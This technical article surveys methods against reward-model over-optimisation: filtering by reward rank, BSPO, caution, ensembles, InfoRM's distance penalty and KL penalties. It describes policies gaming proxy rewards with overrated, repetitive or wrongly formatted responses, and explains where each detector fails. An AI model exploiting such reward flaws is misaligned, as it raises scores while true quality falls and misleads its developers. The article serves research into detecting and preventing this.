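An evaluator who removes out-of-set outputs before measuring will not see how the reward model scores them. Removing them can also hide that the policy is getting worse. Suppose that of 1,000 outputs, 600 are correct, 360 are wrong and 40 are out-of-set, so accuracy on the accepted outputs is 62.5%. After more training, 350 are correct, 150 are wrong and 500 are out-of-set. Accuracy on the accepted outputs has risen to 70%, but the share of all outputs that are correct has fallen from 60% to 35%. The Skywork developers saw this pattern when they discarded truncated responses.

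The evaluator should therefore report each checkpoint's rejection rate beside its filtered results. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) similarly tracks the share of truncated outputs as a separate metric. The evaluator should also score the rejected outputs and keep the scores, because the reward model's fault will matter again if someone changes the filter or uses the reward model without it.

Failures of the checking program should be counted separately, because an overall error rate would hide them. One of Xin's verifiers returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewritten answers and could not parse the others. It accepted every rewritten answer that it judged, so all its failures on correct answers came from parsing, not strict rules. It also accepted wrong answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%.

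### Filtering by reward rank

Zhang and colleagues filter by the reward itself, which seems to conflict with distrusting extreme scores. They had a policy write ten programs for each of 164 coding problems, grouped the programs by reward, and compared each group's reward with how often its programs worked. High and low rewards corresponded to more consistent results than middle ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that programs that match a known solution or contain an obvious error are easy to judge, while programs that take an unusual approach are hard to judge.

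Their method, PF-PPO, samples several responses to each prompt, ranks them by reward and trains on only some of them. To choose which to keep, they calculated R², the share of the variation in correctness explained by a straight-line fit to the reward.

| Responses used in training | R² before training | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.886 | 80.2% | 29.8% |
| Best only | 0.454 | 75.8% | 16.8% |
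| Best or a random other, equally often | 0.922 | 82.9% | 33.0% |
| Best or worst, equally often | 0.952 | 82.4% | 30.4% |

Training on the best response alone did badly, probably because the policy also needs bad examples to learn from. The gains from the other two filters are modest. On HumanEval, a gain of 2.7 percentage points amounts to four or five problems. Zhang and colleagues also reported each method's best result from five passes through the training prompts.

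Their evidence that extreme rewards are more reliable is also weaker than it looks. Removing the middle of a range raises R² even if the reward is equally noisy everywhere, because the remaining rewards are further apart. Pass rates also vary most by chance when they are near 50%. In a group of 40 programs, the standard error is about 8 percentage points at a pass rate of 50% and 3 at 95%, so mid-range rewards would look less consistent even if the reward model were not at fault. In a second table, the filter that mixes the best response with random others has an R² of 0.841, which is lower than with no filter. That filter still gave the best HumanEval result.

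The finding is compatible with distrusting extreme scores, because "high" means something different in each case. Zhang and colleagues' high rewards were in the upper part of the range for a policy's ordinary programs, on a scale from −1 to 1. If valid answers score 0 or 1 and an output outside the valid set scores 10, that score is far outside any range in which someone has checked the reward model against correct answers.

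Ranking alone would give such an output more influence. In the group of five, keeping only the best and worst responses would keep the out-of-set output and one wrong answer, and drop both correct ones. The out-of-set output would make up half of the group's training data instead of a fifth. If the membership filter runs first, the same ranking keeps one correct and one wrong answer.

Neither filter catches a wrong answer that looks convincing and has a valid form. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a program that should write fractions as decimals, with repeating digits in brackets, turns 1/3 into "0(.3)" instead of "0.(3)". It still got a high reward because it closely resembles two correct solutions.

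Using a learned score only to select responses can limit the damage from such errors. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a learned model to score the reasoning steps in mathematics solutions in *Beyond Correctness*. Adding that score to the reward for a correct answer lowered a 7-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy from 49.9% to 47.3% and made its responses long and repetitive. When they used the score only to choose which correct and incorrect solutions to train on, accuracy rose to 51.7%. Used this way, an extreme score could get a solution into the training data but could not increase its reward. The method needs extra samples because it discards some, and Ye and colleagues warn that it may remove valid solutions that the scoring model is biased against.

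## What can be done when the valid answers cannot be listed?

A request for a letter of apology has more good answers than anyone could list, so a developer can't use a list to choose which responses to score. The developer can instead estimate how similar a response is to the reward model's training data. This estimate has to come from something other than the reward, because a detector built from rewards alone, such as the energy score, treats a wrongly high reward as a sign of similarity.

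A developer can use the estimate as a filter or as a penalty. Suppose an ordinary response has a reward of 3 and an unfamiliarity of 1, and a strange one has a reward of 9 and an unfamiliarity of 5. A filter that rejects any response with an unfamiliarity above 4 removes the strange one, however high its reward. A penalty of one point per unit of unfamiliarity changes the rewards to 2 and 4, so the strange response still scores higher. Most of the methods below subtract a penalty, so a high enough reward can outweigh it.

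### Tokens that the training data does not support

Dai and colleagues define a response as unsupported if it contains even one token that the reward model's training data does not support. They base their training method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), on this definition.

To estimate how probable each token is in that data, Dai and colleagues keep the language model's original output layer, or head, which predicts the next token and which developers usually remove. They train it together with the head that produces the score, on the same network:

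loss = pairwise loss + 0.01 × (−log probability of the tokens in the training responses)

Producing the token probabilities takes almost no extra memory or computation. At three model sizes, the two-headed model ranked test pairs about as accurately as an ordinary reward model.

BSPO then changes PPO's value function, a network that predicts the final reward from the text written so far. PPO compares the predicted value before and after each token. If the value rises, the token becomes more probable, and if it falls, the token becomes less probable. The BSPO rule for training the value function is

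value after a token = the usual estimate, if the token's probability is above the threshold

value after a token = −15, otherwise

Dai and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0001. They chose −15 because it is below any value that the policy could otherwise reach.

Suppose the value is 1.0 before a token. A supported token that raises it to 1.2 has an advantage of +0.2, the same as in ordinary PPO. An unsupported token has an advantage of −16, even if the reward model would have given the finished response an extreme score.

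The calculation above, like the proofs, covers only one step. PPO usually adds the changes at later steps too, giving less weight to more distant ones. BSPO lowers only the value directly after the unsupported token, so the value may recover after the next token. If it returns to 1.0, the next step contributes +16, and with a common weight of 0.95 per step, the total for the unsupported token is −16 + 0.95 × 16 = −0.8. The strength of the penalty therefore depends on how much weight PPO gives to later steps.

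Dai and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the policy keeps improving until it has the highest proxy reward of any policy that uses only supported tokens. This guarantee does not protect against the reward model overrating a supported response.

### How well BSPO worked

In the main experiments, Dai and colleagues simulated the gold reward with an 8-billion-parameter model they trained on 57,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They used this model to relabel 30,000 pairs and trained proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on the new labels. They then optimised the language model Alpaca-7B against each proxy.

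To test their definition of "unfamiliar", they collected the responses that ordinary PPO produced during training and paired each with the starting policy's response to the same prompt. In the run with the widest gap, the proxy's accuracy, measured by agreement with the gold model, was 75.9% on supported responses and 58.1% on unsupported ones. The figures were 71.6% and 62.3% in one repeat with a different random seed, and 74.8% and 59.0% in another. The gap averaged about 14 percentage points over the three runs.

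Part of the gap may come from response length. If one ordinary token in 1,000 falls below the threshold, a 100-token response has a 10% chance of being labelled unsupported, and a 300-token response has a 26% chance. Ordinary PPO's responses grew almost to the maximum length during training, so the unsupported group probably contained more long responses. The gold model is also a reward model, and strange responses may be unlike its training data too. The 58.1% agreement shows that the two models often disagree on such responses, but not that the proxy is always wrong when they do.

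With BSPO, both the proxy reward and the gold reward rose throughout training for all three proxies, and BSPO reached the highest gold reward each time. With most of the other methods, the gold reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply as those methods over-optimised, but stayed low under BSPO. This is partly because BSPO trains the policy to avoid those tokens, so its higher gold reward is stronger evidence that the method works.

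BSPO also did best on a second dataset and in a test where 15% of the proxy's training labels were wrong. Its results were similar for thresholds of 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000001. The gold reward improved more slowly at 0.001 and 0.0000001, perhaps because the higher threshold rejects legitimate tokens and the lower one misses unfamiliar ones.

The main limitation is the simulated gold reward, which is more consistent than human judgement. Dai and colleagues therefore ran another test without one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model directly on UltraFeedback preferences and had GPT-4o compare the resulting policies at two points in training. The table gives each policy's win rate against the starting policy.

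| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The order matches the simulation. But the evaluation uses GPT-4o in place of people, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4, so the training labels and the evaluation may share biases.

Checking tokens one at a time can also miss bad responses. Language models predict repeated text easily, so once a response has repeated a sentence several times, every token of the next repetition may be highly probable. A policy could then write a useless response with no unsupported tokens. The average results don't show how often this happens.

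### Predicting the reward model's features

BSPO works only during training and requires the reward model's training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) proposes a method for best-of-N that works with a finished reward model. The method, called caution, reverses an older technique called curiosity, in which a network learns to predict some feature of the situations an agent has already met. The network's errors are larger in new situations, so curiosity gives the agent a bonus for error to encourage it to explore, while caution applies a penalty instead.

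The method uses two networks. The target is the first ten layers of the reward model, which stay fixed and turn a prompt and response into a set of hidden features, T. The predictor is a smaller network that learns to produce the same features, P, from the same text. Yu and colleagues trained it on up to 5,000 responses that their policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had written to GSM8K training questions. This requires no human labels or correct answers. Best-of-N then picks the response with the highest cautious reward:

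cautious reward = r − λ × ‖P − T‖²

The last term is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features. It should be small for responses like those in the predictor's training set and large for others.

In the experiments, Yu and colleagues first rescaled rewards and prediction errors to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then combined them as

score = (1 − w) × reward − w × prediction error

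The main results appear to use w = 0.8, which corresponds to λ = 4 in the formula above. The appendix also mentions 0.2, but the main result of 81.1% is much closer to what 0.8 gives in a separate test of different weights (81.0%) than to what 0.2 gives (72.5%). With w = 0.8, a response whose reward is 10 standard deviations above its rival's still ranks higher unless its prediction error is at least 2.5 standard deviations higher.

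The reward model came from OpenAssistant. The table shows the accuracy of the selected responses with 512 samples per question. MATH-500 has harder mathematics problems than GSM8K, and BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, many of which are not mathematical.

| Selected by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward and familiarity (caution) | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
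| Familiarity alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

Caution improved accuracy on all three datasets, although the predictor was trained only on GSM8K questions. On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward alone peaked at 79.3% and then declined as the number of samples grew, while caution's best result was 82.6%. With 512 samples for both, caution's gain was 9.6 percentage points. The 15.5% gain that Yu and colleagues mention is relative, and it compares caution's best result with the reward's final one.

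### How much of the gain comes from the reward?

Familiarity alone ignores the reward and picks the response with the smallest prediction error. On BIG-Bench Hard, adding the reward back, as caution does, halved accuracy from 22.1% to 11.0%. Caution beat the reward alone there mainly because it reduced the influence of a reward that still lowered accuracy.

Familiarity also improved accuracy on its own, not just by cancelling the reward's errors. With only one sample, all three rules return the same response, so ordinary sampling can't be much more accurate than 17.3%, the lowest of the three rules' best results. Familiarity alone was almost five points more accurate than that.

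On GSM8K, familiarity alone accounts for 8.8 of the 9.6 points, and the reward adds the other 0.8. The reported uncertainties are smaller than 0.8 points, but they come from repeating the sampling three times and don't account for how the results might vary with different questions. The evidence that caution combines two useful signals is therefore weak, and on MATH-500 the combination did worse than familiarity alone.

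The examples suggest that familiarity here partly measures whether a response follows the required format. The prompt asked the policy to end with a line containing only a marker and the final number. Of 1,000 responses to a question about laundry, the one with the highest reward was long, wrong and missing that line, and caution ranked it 996th. On a question about rodents in a pet shop, caution raised a short, correct response with the required line from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues say that on easier problems, familiarity alone at least removes responses in the wrong format.

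A much simpler program could check for that line, as with listed answers. If a developer discarded every response without the line and then used the ordinary reward, some or most of the improvement might remain. Yu and colleagues compared caution with other sampling rules, including a version of Huang and colleagues' rule, but a format check would be a more informative comparison.

Other tests show that the choice of features matters. When the predictor's target was a network with random weights, accuracy at 512 samples never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features. Predictors that copied the reward model's architecture had about half the training error of simpler ones but led to lower accuracy (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2%). Yu and colleagues think that a very capable predictor also learns to reproduce the features of unfamiliar responses, which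 removes the signal used to detect them.

They also prove that caution helps in a simplified setting. The rewards are linear, the responses follow a normal distribution, and the proxy is exactly right about some features of a response but has errors in others. In this setting, best-of-N loses a fixed share of the gold reward it could have gained:

share lost = 1 − 1/√(1 + variance of the errors / variance of the gold reward)

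With equal variances, the share is 29%. With caution, the loss becomes negligible compared with the best available gold reward as N grows. But the gold reward never falls in this setting, even with ordinary best-of-N, so the theorem doesn't explain the decline that caution is meant to prevent. It also assumes that the proxy makes no errors on familiar features.

In the experiments, however, "familiar" means similar to the policy's typical responses, because the predictor was trained on those and not on the reward model's data. A response that the policy often produces will have a small penalty even if nothing like it was in the reward model's training data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that using the prompts from the reward model's training would be closer to the ideal. Using the responses too, where the developer has them, would be better still.

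The OpenAssistant reward model was also weak, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments, so it is uncertain how much caution would add to a stronger reward model.

### Ensembles and their shared errors

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response, so that a developer can lower the reward wherever they disagree. Coste and co-authors studied two ways of doing this in 2023, and Dai and colleagues tested both with four reward models:

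worst-case reward = the lowest score in the ensemble

uncertainty-weighted reward = mean score − λ × variance of the scores

In this invented example, λ is 0.5.

| Response | Four scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and good | 3, 3, 2, 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.75 |
| Strange, overrated by one model | 9, 1, 0, 2 | 3 | 0 | −3.25 |
| Strange, overrated by all four | 9, 8, 10, 9 | 9 | 8 | 8.75 |
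| New and very good | 7, 1, 5, 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both rules correctly rank the ordinary response above the one that a single model overrates. Neither helps when all four models make the same mistake. Both also reject the very good new response, because the models score it differently.

Reward models that have a lot in common are likely to make the same mistakes. The four in Dai and colleagues' ensembles had the same base model and training data, and differed only in their random seeds. In the simulated tests, the ensembles did not reliably prevent over-optimisation. With the uncertainty-weighted rule, responses grew almost to the maximum length, as they did with ordinary PPO. The worst-case rule produced shorter responses, and in the GPT-4o test it kept the policy slightly better than its starting point. Eisenstein and co-authors had already concluded in 2023 that ensembles reduce over-optimisation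 but don't eliminate it, as both Dai and colleagues and Yu and colleagues report.

Reward models built from different base models might share fewer errors, since the base model influences scores that the preference data don't determine. But they can all still learn the same bias from people's preferences. If annotators favour long answers, for example, all the reward models can learn to overrate length.

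Another problem is that the zero of the reward scale is arbitrary. If one model's scores all happen to be 100 lower than the others', the lowest score will always come from that model, and the ensemble will give the same scores as that model alone while using four times the compute. A developer therefore has to put the scores on a common scale before taking the lowest, ideally for each prompt separately.

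Bukharin and colleagues' results also favour using disagreement as an alarm instead of a constant penalty.

### Outliers in a compressed representation

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to remove misleading features from the reward model itself. Their reward model first compresses the prompt and response into a short list of numbers, the code, and then computes the reward from the code alone. During training, it adds random noise to the code and pays a penalty for every detail that stands out above the noise:

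loss = pairwise loss + β × KL divergence of the code from a standard normal distribution

A feature is worth keeping only if it improves the predicted preferences enough to outweigh the penalty for keeping it. This is meant to make the model drop accidental features of the training data.

In simulations with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, an ordinary reward model led to over-optimisation, especially when a quarter of its training labels were wrong. With InfoRM, the proxy and gold rewards kept rising together. InfoRM also performed better than the ordinary model when the policy trained on prompts from a different dataset.

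The compressed codes also helped detect over-optimised responses. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 identify these responses using a list of known symptoms, such as excessive caution, ignoring the request and meaningless repetition. Most of the responses it flagged had codes far from those of the starting policy's responses. In one run with an ordinary reward model, a measure of this distance jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

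Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turned the distance into a penalty. They describe the codes of the starting policy's responses by their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the codes vary in each direction. The distance of a new code s is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)]

adjusted reward = r − γ × D

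This distance measures a deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. A code 3 units from the mean has a distance of 1 in a direction where the standard deviation is 3, but a distance of 6 where it is 0.5. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as over-optimised had much larger distances than the others, for four language models and on all fifteen datasets.

A developer can also use the same distance to monitor training. If the codes follow a normal distribution, D² has a known distribution, so the developer can flag any response with a distance so large that it would occur less than 1% of the time. The share of flagged responses should be about 1% at the start, and a clear rise is a reason to stop training or strengthen the penalty.

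GPT-4 also compared the final policies. Each cell in the table gives the wins and losses of Llama 2 7B trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty against a policy trained another way. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 59.8% / 10.9% | 65.8% / 6.4% |
| Ordinary reward model, KL penalty | 66.3% / 9.6% | 42.8% / 16.1% |
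| Ensemble, worst case | 45.5% / 16.7% | 51.3% / 14.9% |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 50.3% / 15.9% | 56.5% / 10.8% |
| InfoRM, no penalty | 28.2% / 24.2% | 39.2% / 16.3% |
| InfoRM, KL penalty | 57.0% / 13.0% | 30.0% / 24.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the compressed reward model rather than the distance penalty. Against InfoRM alone, InfoRM with the penalty had a win rate only four points above its loss rate on helpfulness prompts, but 23 points above it on harmlessness prompts.

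This approach fails if the compression discards the feature that makes a response strange. For example, if punctuation never helped to predict preferences in the training data, the code might not record it. A response without punctuation would then have an ordinary code and a small distance. The evidence that the approach detects faults also depends on GPT-4 and a list of known symptoms, so it provides little support for detecting faults that nobody has described yet.

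Miao and colleagues found only a weak link between outliers and over-optimised responses in reward models without the compression, so a developer can't expect this distance to give the same result for an ordinary reward model. Caution got a useful signal from an ordinary reward model's features, but it measured prediction error instead of distance, and the signal may have mostly reflected format.

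### KL penalties

The KL penalty is the simplest remedy because it needs only the starting policy's token probabilities, so it doesn't depend on what the reward model was trained on.

Suppose training raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in ten. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × log(100,000), or 0.58, whether the token is common in the reward model's training data or never occurs there. That penalty is far too small if the token leads to an extreme reward, and unnecessary if it leads to a better answer that the reward model can judge well. BSPO gives the token a value of −15 in the first case and leaves its value unchanged in the second.

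Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with KL penalties of several strengths. The gold reward kept rising at larger KL divergences with BSPO, whereas with the KL penalties it rose consistently only while the policy stayed near its starting point. This supports their argument that the region where a reward model is accurate is not the same as the region around the starting policy.

In the *InfoRM* simulations, a weak KL penalty made training with an ordinary reward model more stable, but raising its coefficient above 0.001 lowered the final gold reward. Another set-up could need a quite different coefficient, because the penalty's effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

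The 2025 results show that the effect of a KL penalty also depends on the prompts. With the penalty, the ordinary reward model's policy did worse on helpfulness prompts and much better on harmlessness prompts, judging by how often each version lost to the same opponent. The same happened when Miao and colleagues added the penalty to InfoRM. On harmlessness prompts, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty beat InfoRM without one for two other language models, by 27.3% to 25.1% for Llama 3 8B and 37.8% to 29.7% for Qwen2.5 7B. A KL penalty is therefore a serious alternative to InfoRM, although it would have looked useless if compared only on helpfulness prompts.

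Limiting the proxy reward directly doesn't solve the problem either. Dai and colleagues tested Constrained PPO, which holds the proxy reward near the level it had reached in earlier runs just before the gold reward began to fall. The proxy reward stayed near that level, but the gold reward continued to change, so policies with the same proxy reward can differ greatly in quality.

### Choosing a method without rejecting good new responses

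The choice often depends on what the developer has access to.

| Method | What it needs | Where it applies the penalty | Works with a downloaded reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSPO | The reward model's training data and a second head | Single tokens, during training | Only if the data are available |
| Caution | The reward model's hidden features and typical responses | Whole responses, in best-of-N | Yes, if its weights are public |
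| Ensemble | Several reward models on a common scale | Whole responses, in best-of-N or training | Yes, if there are several suitable ones |
| Compressed representation | A reward model trained with compression, and responses from the starting policy | Whole responses, during training | Only if it was built this way |
| KL penalty | The starting policy's probabilities | Single tokens, during training | Yes |

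A developer could turn any of these measures into a filter by choosing a cut-off, but the filter could also reject good responses that are unfamiliar. Suppose 1% of 10,000 responses are faulty, and a filter rejects 90% of the faulty ones and 5% of the good ones. It rejects 90 faulty responses and 495 good ones, so about 85% of the rejected responses are good.

Losing 5% of the good responses matters more than losing a random 5% would, because these are the unusual ones and may include answers better than anything the policy normally writes. BSPO can reject such answers over a single word, because a reasonable token can have a probability below 0.0001 in a place where thousands of tokens would fit, such as a person's name.

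A penalty is less strict, because an unfamiliar response can still win if its reward is high enough. This helps both excellent new responses and badly overrated ones. Both have high reward and high unfamiliarity, so no choice of λ, β or γ can separate them. Separating them requires new information, such as a human judgement, a correct answer or a test that the response must pass.

Unfamiliar prompts make the problem worse. Dai and colleagues point out that for some prompts, every response may be unfamiliar to the reward model. A filter would then reject the whole batch, and a penalty would mostly favour whichever response looks most like an answer to some other question. In best-of-N, the developer can return an ordinary sample for such a prompt or pass the prompt to a person.

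During training, people can label a sample of the rejected or heavily penalised responses. If many are good, the penalty is too strong. Adding these labelled responses to the reward model's training data also helps the next version judge similar responses directly, much as fresh labels corrected the reward model in the Atari experiments.
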